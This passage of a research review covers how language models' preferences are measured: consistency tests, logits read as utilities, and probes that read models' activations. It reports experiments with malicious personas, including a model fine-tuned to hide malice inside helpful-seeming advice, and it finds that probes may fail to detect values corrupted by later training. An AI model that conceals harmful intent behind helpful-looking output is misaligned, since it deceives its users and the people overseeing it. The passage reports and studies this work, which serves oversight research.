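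In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) points out that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He suggests richer tests, since a language model can easily answer thousands of questions. He also proposes training models to satisfy GARP by penalising any CCEI below 1, but acknowledges that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible goals.

### Moral trade-offs and assigned roles

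Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, turned a moral questionnaire into a budget problem. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm, or to risk harming a few people to save many. In each of 160 rounds the answers had to satisfy a constraint such as

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

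so that one more point of agreement with the first statement cost two points elsewhere. In other rounds some answers counted down from 5, which reversed the direction of the trade-off. The model saw 100 sets of answers that met the constraint and picked one.

Seror compared each model with random choice. He simulated 1,000 sets of random picks from the menus the model was given, and the model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of those sets had a CCEI as high as its own. Seven of the 39 models passed. About two would have passed by chance if all 39 had chosen at random, so some models probably do choose more consistently than that, but it is hard to say which. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that had answered 0 to every statement when its answers were unconstrained.

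The absolute scores were low, and one model passed with a CCEI of 0.333. This is partly because a menu of 100 randomly drawn options may leave out the one the model would have liked best. Comparing 100 lists of five numbers is also hard, and several models answered "Option 1" every time. A failure on this test could therefore reflect trouble with the format rather than a lack of stable moral preferences.

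Studies disagree on whether assigning a model a role makes its choices less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found in *Economic Rationality under Specialization* that roles such as economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced models' compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas, including several occupations, and found no effect on consistency in any of their four models. The personas did change how the models behaved in games such as dividing money with another player, so a model can be consistent under every persona while following a different utility function under each. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within any batch of choices tested for consistency.

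### Logits as utilities

All these experiments infer utilities from answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026) avoid that inference where possible in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They describe two investment portfolios to a model, have it complete "I choose Option" with a single letter, and record the logits of A and B.

They justify treating these logits as utilities by proving that sampling from a softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, is equivalent to choosing by McFadden's logit model. Suppose each token i has a fixed utility equal to its logit zᵢ, and on each trial the model adds noise scaled by the temperature T and picks the token with the highest total:

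Uᵢ = zᵢ + T εᵢ

The noise terms εᵢ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The proof is short:

1. Token i wins if zᵢ/T + εᵢ is the largest such sum, or equivalently if e^(−εᵢ) / e^(zᵢ/T) is the smallest such ratio.
2. When ε has a Gumbel distribution, e^(−ε) has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average.
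3. Dividing by e^(zᵢ/T) speeds up the clock, so token i now "arrives" at a rate of rᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) per minute.
4. The probability that token i arrives first is its share of the total rate, rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ, which is the softmax formula.

If the logits are 3 for "A" and 1 for "B", the rates at temperature 1 are e³ = 20.1 and e¹ = 2.7, so the model answers "A" 88% of the time. At temperature 2 the rates are e^1.5 = 4.5 and e^0.5 = 1.6, and it answers "A" 73% of the time. The same noise draws can lead to different answers at the two temperatures. If the draws are −0.4 for "A" and 0.9 for "B", the totals at temperature 1 are 2.6 and 1.9, and the model answers "A". Temperature 2 doubles the noise, so the totals are 2.2 and 2.8, and the model answers "B". The utilities are the same at both temperatures, because multiplying the logarithm of the odds by the temperature gives a gap of 2 in each case.

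The equivalence holds for any token in any prompt, so it is limited evidence about values. After "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" is also a utility in this sense, although nobody would say the model prefers Paris. Because the model computes new logits for every prompt, Buchanan and Foster also test whether the logits behave like stable preferences across prompts.

### Six checks on twelve models

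They tested seven models whose logits they could read directly and five proprietary ones, for which they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. The six checks were:

- completeness: how much probability the model gives to the permitted letters
- reflexivity: whether it gives two identical portfolios equal probability
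- monotonicity: whether it favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk
- transitivity: whether its choices across three pairs avoid a cycle
- continuity: whether a portfolio that changes gradually from worse than a reference to better passes a point of indifference
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both

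The last of these is Luce's axiom, which a softmax guarantees only within a single prompt.

Position bias would distort most of these checks, so Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders, measured the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" in each, and took half the difference between the two gaps. In the earlier example, the model leans towards money over a car by 0.5 and towards the letter "A" by 3, so the gap is 3.5 when the money comes first and 2.5 when it comes second. Half the difference is 0.5, the true preference. Working with logits also removes a bias that varies from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

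Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two letters. The other results varied more. A score of 1 is perfect in the first three columns, and a higher β means more risk aversion.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Risk aversion β |
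|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
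| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Transitivity was nearly perfect except for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But these scores describe preferences after correcting for position, and a model shown only one order may answer differently. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, position never decided the seven open-weight models' choices when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. But when a higher return came with a higher risk, the models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, and when the two portfolios were about equally good, they did so 42% of the time. These findings contradict the claim in the paper's main results that position bias is harmless because it matters only between identical portfolios.

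Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 means that a third portfolio, which nobody should want, changed the odds between two others roughly fifteenfold. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%. However, the independence and reflexivity indices both depend on the size of the logits, so raising the temperature would improve both scores for any model without changing what it prefers. Llama 3.1 8B scored best on both indices, but it also had by far the weakest preferences. A unit of utility moved its logits by 0.039, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4.

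In the same paper, Buchanan and Foster confirmed the effect of scale by training three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but logits of different sizes. Independence was 0.95 in the copy with the smallest logits, 0.86 with logits twice as large and 0.50 with logits four times as large. Scale doesn't explain everything, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had strong preferences and still scored 0.802.

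A probe that reads each portfolio alone gives the same difference in value between two portfolios whatever else is on the menu. If adding a third portfolio changes the odds of choosing one over the other fifteenfold, no fixed rule for converting that difference into odds can be right for both menus. The probe could still rank the portfolios correctly. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

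### Measuring and installing an attitude to risk

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. With β = 0 only the return matters, and a higher β penalises risk more. They estimated β from how the corrected logit gaps, or the sampled choices, varied with return and risk.

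All twelve models had a positive β, meaning they were risk averse, but the estimates differed by a factor of nearly four. A portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% has the same utility as one with a return of 11% and a standard deviation of 30% when β is 5/885, or about 0.0056. The estimates imply that Ministral, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o would usually pick the safer portfolio and the other eight models the riskier one.

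Some of the differences between models depend on wording, so they are less reliable than they appear in the table. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the sentences describing the portfolios with a compact list of the same numbers, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091, the second highest of the seven open-weight models, to 0.00015, the lowest. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Gemma 4's barely changed.

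How well one utility per portfolio fits also depends on the menus. On menus selected to spread out the differences in return and risk, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the open-weight models' corrected logit gaps. On randomly drawn menus, it explained 48% to 71%. Some drop is expected because smaller differences leave less variance to explain. The rest of the drop could mean that the formula has the wrong shape, or that how a model values a portfolio depends on the alternatives on the menu.

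Buchanan and Foster also trained models to have chosen attitudes to risk. For a target β, they calculated the utility gap in each training menu and adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until its logit gaps matched, with extra penalties to discourage position bias and sensitivity to a third option. On new menus, a model trained towards β = 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and one trained towards 0.0045 had 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the reported standard errors imply intervals that exclude them. The misses are small. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both models.

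The training and test menus used the same kind of question, so the result doesn't show that the new attitude would carry over to other financial decisions. But the training does produce a model with a known utility function, which is rare. Researchers could train a probe on such a model's earlier activations and check it against the installed utilities instead of utilities estimated from choices.

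### The match that is guaranteed

For a single-letter answer, the last internal score agrees with the choice by construction. Apart from some rescaling, the model calculates each letter's logit by multiplying the final residual-stream vector x by a fixed set of weights for that letter. The gap between the two logits is therefore

z_A − z_B = (w_A − w_B) · x

This has the same form as a linear probe, and its sign always gives the more likely letter, with no training on choices. Perfect agreement at this point results from how the model produces text, and would also hold if the model answered at random or always favoured the letter "A".

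The gap is also a score for a letter in one prompt, so Buchanan and Foster had to correct for position and compare many menus to get a value for a portfolio, much as they would have with ordinary choices. Using the logits avoids sampling error, but the utilities still come from the model's decisions.

The open question is whether earlier activations contain a value for each option that predicts the decision. The model has not yet read the second portfolio when it processes the tokens that describe the first, so the activations there can't contain the result of the comparison. The softmax does not guarantee that a score decoded from those activations will agree with the answer.

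Written reasoning creates another gap between what a model represents at first and what it finally picks. When a model reasons before answering, its final logits depend on the text it has just written, and the overall probability of answering "A" is an average over everything it might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A given that reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning favours A in half of its attempts and B in the other half, and the model then picks the favoured option 99% of the time. The final logits will show a strong preference in every attempt, although the model picks each option half the time overall.

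Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Estimated risk aversion fell by over 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The logits responded more strongly to utility in all four, but position bias grew to between 1.6 and 3.2 times its previous size relative to the strength of preference. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias also switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. A valuation decoded before the model starts writing would match the final answer only if it already reflected these changes.

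## Probes trained to predict a model's own choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether values decoded from one option at a time can predict choices by training linear probes on the activations for their 500 outcomes. The probes produced a mean and a variance for each outcome, and the researchers used Thurstone's formula to convert these into the probability that the model would pick one outcome over another. In larger models, the probes' accuracy was closer to that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

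It is not clear why probes do better in larger models. These models may represent value more distinctly. But their choices also fit a single scale better, which gives the probe a cleaner target. They also represent the content of a text in more detail, which would help even a probe that detected only the type of outcome described, rather than its value.

### Six thousand tasks and two models

Gilg and colleagues used twelve times as many options, 6,000 tasks from five collections: real requests to ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition maths, harmful requests, and prompts designed to set one value against another. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the penalty on large weights, and 1,000 to test the result. The probe again read each task alone, at the end of the user's message. They studied both Gemma-3-27B and a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

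| Correlation between readings and fitted utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks on topics absent from training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

For the second row, the researchers left each of the 14 topics out of training in turn and pooled the predictions. A probe that could only recognise its training topics would have done badly, so the small drop for Gemma is good evidence that the probe detects something more general.

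Pooling makes the result harder to interpret because the correlation depends both on whether the probe places a whole unseen topic at the right level and on whether it ranks the tasks within that topic correctly. If the probe gave every harmful request the same low score and every piece of fiction the same high score, the pooled correlation could still be high, even though the probe would not distinguish between stories.

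### Why predicting utilities is easier than predicting choices

A correlation of 0.867 leaves room for many wrong predictions about pairs. If readings and utilities both follow bell curves and correlate at r, the probability that the probe puts two randomly drawn tasks in the same order as their utilities is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

This comes to 83% for Gemma and 89% for Qwen. The errors fall mostly on tasks of similar value. For two tasks whose utilities differ by d standard deviations, the probability is

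Φ( r d / √(2(1 − r²)) )

With r = 0.867, the probe correctly orders 99% of pairs whose utilities differ by two standard deviations, but only 62% of pairs whose utilities differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. A wide pool of tasks contains many easy pairs, which keep the correlation high.

A probe that predicted the utilities perfectly would still get some choices wrong. The model sometimes picks the lower-valued task because of the tasks' positions or random sampling. Fitting the utilities averages out these effects, so a probe trained and tested on utilities doesn't have to account for them.

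*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that the probe predicted 77% of pairwise choices and the utilities themselves predicted about 87%, which it treats as the cap on the probe's accuracy. Random guessing would get 50%, so the probe achieved 27 of the utilities' roughly 37 percentage points of improvement over chance. A predictor that also used the order of the tasks might exceed this cap.

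### How much a text encoder can predict

A text encoder has no access to Gemma's activations, but it can predict some of Gemma's preferences because a text's topic is correlated with how much a model likes it. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) describe the same effect in embeddings of people's written opinions. Standard embeddings measure similarity of meaning, and they contain "a coarse preference signal" because people who express similar opinions tend to agree with similar statements.

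Oscar Gilg first compared the probe with a small encoder called MiniLM. On topics left out of training, MiniLM's predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe. A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* objected that a model with 22 million parameters was not a fair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 8 billion. A probe trained on the base version of Gemma, meaning the model before its training as an assistant, reached 0.63, and Gilg found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B did almost as well. Much of the original gap therefore came from using a weak encoder.

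The later paper uses the larger encoder throughout. Gilg and colleagues report that the probe beat it in both models, on correlation and on pairwise accuracy, and by a wider margin on unseen topics. The remaining advantage is consistent with the probe decoding a valuation, but it would also appear if Gemma's activations simply contained task details that matter for its preferences and that the encoder leaves out.

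The comparison with base Gemma has a similar problem. The assistant version's lead was largest on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding. Assistant training concentrates on these areas, so it may have given the model new valuations of them, but it might also have taught the model to gather information about the task at the boundary before its reply, where the probe reads it. Gilg himself raised this more mundane explanation when discussing the report.

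The same reader proposed training probes on model A's activations to predict model B's choices, and vice versa, which could help separate these accounts. If each model's own activations predicted its choices best, a good description of the task could not be the whole explanation. The test would work only if the two models had clearly different preferences, and Gilg noted that models' preferences tend to be similar.

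Results from early layers also indicate how much content contributes to the probe's predictions. In a comparison of 20 layers of Gemma, a probe on layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6, though by that point a model has done little beyond combining nearby words. The correlation then rose smoothly to about 0.83 in the best layers, around the middle of the network, with no layer at which a preference signal suddenly appeared.

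### The same task under a changed preference

The researchers changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. They wrote prompts that made the model like or dislike each of eight subjects that the probe had not been trained on, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. For six tasks on each subject, they measured how much the prompt changed both how often the model chose the task and the probe's reading.

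The two changes correlated at about 0.95 on the tasks related to the prompt, and Gilg and colleagues obtained similar results with Gemma and Qwen. A reading that registered only whether the prompt was positive or negative could produce a correlation this high, because half the prompts push preferences up and half push them down. Suppose liking a subject raises a task's share by 30 percentage points on average, disliking it lowers the share by 50, and individual tasks vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10. Such a reading would then correlate with the change in choices at 0.97. In the first report, the correlation was 0.65 when tasks unrelated to the prompt were included.

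Refitting the utilities under each prompt is a harder test, because the probe has to predict a whole new ranking. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the new utilities barely correlated with the default ones (0.11), so a probe that only tracked Gemma's default preferences would have failed. The probe's readings correlated with the new utilities at 0.63 and predicted 66% of choices, so they followed the change in preferences, though much less accurately than they matched the default ones.

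It is harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting praise or criticism when a prompt contains both. Gilg and colleagues told a model that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse, and then gave it a maths problem about cheese. Both statements applied to the task, and the prompt didn't specify which should matter more. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's readings correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. The correlation was 0.86 for prompts that mentioned only the subject, such as a dislike of cheese before a maths problem about cheese.

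These results make simple word matching less plausible, but the wording of the prompts could still help predict the changes. A prompt that calls maths "tedious and draining" uses stronger language than one that calls cheese boring, and an encoder could pick up such differences. Training an encoder to predict the same changes would show how much of the 0.88 depends on the wording.

In the most fine-grained test, the researchers wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed only the last sentence. In one version the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in another the character found them painfully dull. The researchers ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's reading of each changed between the two versions. For Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four.

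The ranking shows that editing one of ten sentences can change the probe's reading for the task most related to it. It is weaker evidence about value, because a probe that detected only which task was most related to the edited sentence and whether the sentence was positive could produce the same ranking. Across all tasks and biographies, changes in the probe's readings correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.62 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen.

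### The evil persona

The most striking test uses Damien Kross, the character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They followed each request with a reply that carried it out, as though the model had written it, and read the probe at the end of that reply. They did the same with a probe trained to predict the same utilities from the text encoder's output on the same conversations.

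| Average reading for harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Damien Kross | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Under the default persona, both probes gave harmful conversations much lower scores. Under Kross, the Gemma probe gave them higher scores, while the encoder probe still gave them lower scores, though the gap shrank by about two thirds. Another persona, Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience, reduced the gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to cause the reversal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that when Gemma plays Kross, it represents the tasks Kross likes as good along a direction found using only the assistant's choices.

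The probes do differ, but by less than the signs suggest. The encoder's reading also moved a long way towards Kross's preferences, although an encoder has no persona to adopt. Text alone can therefore produce a large part of the shift, and the evidence for a valuation is the Gemma probe's additional movement.

The reversal was also limited to one model and one position. At the end of the user's message, where the researchers had trained Gemma's probe, the gap shrank towards zero under Kross but did not change sign. In Qwen it did not change sign at either position. The encoder was also better than the probe at separating harmful from harmless requests at the end of the user's message. This position matters most for the comparison with choices, because a model choosing between two tasks has not yet written a reply to either.

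By the end of a reply, the activations contain much more than the task. Harmful answers are out of character for the assistant and helpful ones are out of character for Kross, so a direction that tracked how well the reply suited the current character would give low scores to harmful replies under the assistant and to harmless ones under Kross, which is the pattern in the data. Gilg and colleagues consider the related possibility that the probe tracks compliance with the persona prompt. They argue against it partly because the training data contained no persona prompts, though they acknowledge that a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences. They also point out that the probe matches the model's choices under conflicting prompts and transfers to characters created by fine-tuning, which need no persona prompt. Their other two arguments rely on steering.

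The results for true and false statements were also mixed. The researchers selected 500 true and 500 false statements that both models judged correctly, and asked the models to say them. The probe, which was trained only on tasks, scored the true statements higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement outscores a random false one 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the false statements scored higher, by 1.84 standard deviations.

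Here the sign changed at the end of the user's message, as it should if the probe measures a valuation. But the encoder also separated true statements from false ones about as well as the probe did, and a plain instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores too. Since wording alone can reverse an encoder's scores, a reversal by itself does not prove that a probe has found a model's valuations.

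### From one persona to another

If every persona used the same internal scale of value, a probe trained on one persona should predict the others' choices from their activations. Gilg and colleagues tested this with seven personas in Gemma: the default assistant, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, the slacker, Aura and Kross. For each pair, they compared the probe's predictions with a baseline, the correlation between the two personas' utilities. A probe that always returned the preferences of the persona it was trained on could do no better than this baseline.

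The probe beat the baseline for all 42 ordered pairs. Kross's utilities and the assistant's correlated at −0.146, but the assistant's probe, applied to Kross's activations, gave predictions that correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243. So Gemma must represent some of Kross's preferences in a form that the assistant's probe can decode.

The shared information is modest, though. Under the bell-curve formula, a correlation of 0.243 means the probe orders about 58% of Kross's task pairs correctly. The baseline is also easier to beat than the text encoder would be. Activations under Kross reflect the persona prompt, whereas the assistant's utilities do not, so a predictor that combined the persona and task descriptions might beat the baseline without decoding any valuation.

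The sign of this result also differs between the two Gemma studies. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.16 with Kross's utilities. That study used a different sample of tasks and read the activations at a neighbouring token. If such changes can reverse the correlation, the assistant's probe does not reliably predict what Kross would choose.

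When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its readings also matched the training persona's preferences more closely than the new persona's. Among the six personas other than the assistant, the readings correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.43 with the new persona's.

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason, as the slacker persona shows. Its probe was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst to the others. The slacker's preferences depend largely on how much work a task takes, so a probe can probably predict them by detecting the effort involved, which the other personas care about less. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate on its own persona and transferred best.

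Training on more personas reduces this problem. With the total held at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on personas not used in training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

All these personas came from prompts. Gilg and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a model's preferences through training, by fine-tuning Qwen on 1,485 examples until it behaved as a sadist. It then picked the harmful task in 78% of comparisons, and its scores on general knowledge and school maths stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's. The standard probe's predictions from the sadist's activations had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. The predictions of a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of +0.05 with the default assistant's utilities.

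The sadist's preferences were still readable, because a probe trained on its own activations and choices reached 0.71, but they lay along a different direction from the one that worked for the assistant. This is a serious problem for using probes to check values. A developer would train the probe on a well-behaved model and hope it detects if later training corrupts the model's preferences. In this experiment, the readings of the probe trained on the assistant were almost unrelated to the sadist's preferences.

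The failure might have more to do with Qwen than with fine-tuning, since the successful transfers between prompted personas were in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the standard assistant transferred to eleven characters created by fine-tuning and beat the utility baseline for each of them. For a variant trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice, the utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.14, while the probe reached +0.25. The probe results use the best layer for each character, so they somewhat overstate how well the probe transfers. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent different preferences in a shared space while larger ones keep them separate. If so, probes would transfer worst in the most capable models.

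### Several directions with similar accuracy

On familiar topics, Gemma's preferences can be read from several independent directions in its activations. Gilg and colleagues found this by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating the process. Each new direction was at right angles to the earlier ones, yet the correlation with Gemma's preferences barely fell. On unseen topics, the correlation collapsed after the first removal.

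The later directions seem to encode facts about particular topics that happen to correlate with preference. On familiar topics, their readings matched the utilities about as well as the original probe's did, which is a good reason to distrust a high correlation when the test set resembles the training set.

When the researchers changed Gemma's persona, the second direction tracked the new utilities almost as well as the original one, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third direction's correlation averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive interests but only 0.16 on personas that reversed the usual preferences. Probes that give similar readings for the default assistant can therefore give different readings for another persona. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction with the properties they tested exists, not that it is unique. When a choice doesn't match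 a probe's reading, another equally accurate probe might have given a different reading.

### An accuracy that fell from 95% to 65%

Errors in the evaluation can also make a probe look far better than it is. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects an unusually clear case from the author's own work. The probes were meant to identify which of two replies a person had preferred, not which the model would choose, but any study based on pairs can run into the same problems. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer that runs the same stack of layers four times for each token. The replies came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which a person picked one of two final answers.

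| Accuracy | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network comparing two replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The network's high score came mostly from position. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When he swapped the replies, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%, and in about three quarters of the pairs the network favoured whichever reply came first. Write s(c, r) for its score when the preferred reply c comes before the rejected reply r, with a positive score favouring the first one. The score then splits into two parts:

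content = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

If s(c, r) is 0.8 and s(r, c) is 1.8, the original test counts the pair as correct because 0.8 is positive. But the content part is −0.5, which means the network scored the rejected reply higher, and the order part of 1.3 made the total positive. The corrected accuracy uses only the content part.

The linear probe's 84.5% accuracy came from overlap between the training and test data. Each pair of replies produced two examples, the difference Δ between the replies' activations and its mirror image −Δ, and the random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe without a constant term always gives Δ and −Δ opposite scores, so a probe that had learned to classify one correctly would also classify the other correctly. Overlap also explains why the probe that labelled single replies did much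 worse than chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to give the test reply that label too.

Another error lowered the linear probe's measured accuracy by four to five percentage points in the second version of the paper. The software cut off the ends of long conversations, which removed the replies the probe was supposed to compare. This made the two texts identical in 615 of 8,000 test pairs (another 34 were identical to begin with), and the scoring rule counted every tie as a mistake.

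The Gemma and Qwen studies avoid the errors that inflated Kirin's results. Their probes are applied to one task at a time, so a task's position can't affect its score, and the test tasks were separate from the training tasks. Some test tasks could still be close variants of training tasks, which is another reason to prefer the results on unseen topics.

Kirin also withdrew the first version's claim that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. The evidence had been that the probe on differences did much better than the one on single replies, but for a linear probe

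w · (x_c − x_r) = w · x_c − w · x_r

so scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. To look for a real comparison, Kirin trained two nonlinear networks, one that scored the replies separately and one that read both together. Reading them together raised accuracy from 64.9% to 65.6%, and the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which leaves the question open. The same equation applies to Gemma. A linear probe that predicts choices well from the difference between two tasks' activations has not shown that the model compares them.

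The corrected accuracies are still well above the 52% obtained by always picking the longer reply. Recognising the topic doesn't help on this test, because both replies answer the same request. The results aren't directly comparable with the 77% for Gemma, because people's preferences are noisy and Ouro is a much smaller model. The closest equivalent for Gemma would be the probe's accuracy on pairs of tasks from the same topic.

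## Internal readings obtained without using choices

A probe trained on a model's choices agrees with them partly because it was fitted to them. A reading derived from other material, such as stories about emotions, could easily have been unrelated to the model's choices, so a strong correlation between the two is stronger evidence that the model chooses what it represents favourably.

Choices can still influence the reading, for instance when researchers compare many directions or layers and report the one that best matches the choices. The reading and the choices can also agree because both depend on something else, such as the wording of the options.

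### Emotion directions from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without naming it. They used 171 emotions and 100 topics, with 12 stories for each combination, or 205,200 stories. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its residual-stream vectors from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion is

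v(emotion) = average over its stories − average over all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as the story format. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

To measure preferences, they wrote 64 activities in eight categories, including helpful, social, neutral, aversive and unsafe ones. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for every pair in both orders (64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons), and recorded the answer letter with the higher logit.

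They turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Elo predicts that an option rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

and moves both ratings after each comparison according to how surprising the result was. This is the Bradley–Terry model with strength 10^(R/400). The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Taken literally, the first two scores imply odds of over 500 to 1. But the researchers recorded only which letter was ahead, so a faint preference counted as much as an overwhelming one. The order of the scores is therefore more meaningful than the gaps between them.

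The internal reading came from activations on the tokens describing each activity, in a separate prompt that asked how the model would feel about that activity. Across the 64 activities, the reading for "blissful" correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the reading for "hostile" at −0.74.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model typically chooses the option that activates representations of positive emotions. If readings and scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.71 means that the "blissful" reading ranks about 75% of pairs in the same order as the scores do.

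### Could the best of 171 be a fluke?

With 171 directions to choose from, some will correlate with the scores by chance. If the directions were independent and unrelated to preference, the strongest correlation across 64 unrelated activities would typically be about 0.35 in size, so chance selection alone can't explain a correlation of 0.71.

The activities aren't independent, though. They come in eight groups of eight, and those in the same group resemble each other. If all the activities in a group had the same score and the same reading, there would be only eight data points, and the best of 171 unrelated directions would typically reach a correlation of 0.86. The best of ten would reach 0.67. The actual chance level lies between those for eight and 64 independent data points. Correlations within each group would show how much the result depends on differences between groups.

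Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The best-known figure held up well, with the reading for "content" correlating with the Elo score at 0.70. "Blissful" was not among the 35 strongest emotions, so the best direction varies between models. But the three highest correlations were for "satisfied", "content" and "soothed", and the three lowest were for "repulsed", "disgusted" and "revolted". If the search had only picked up noise, it would be unlikely to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions so neatly.

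Hong also found that 139 of the 171 correlations exceeded 0.3 in size. Emotion directions overlap heavily, so these are not 139 separate confirmations. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5 the main dimension of variation among the directions runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Researchers could avoid the selection problem by choosing a single reading along that dimension before looking at the preferences.

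Hong used the same 64 activities, so the reproduction extends the finding to another model but not to other activities. The categories' average scores were also far apart, with the four most popular between 1151 and 1310, neutral activities at 983, and unsafe, aversive and misaligned ones between 621 and 726. A reading that only separated pleasant activities from unpleasant ones would therefore do well on this list.

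### What the emotion readings might be detecting

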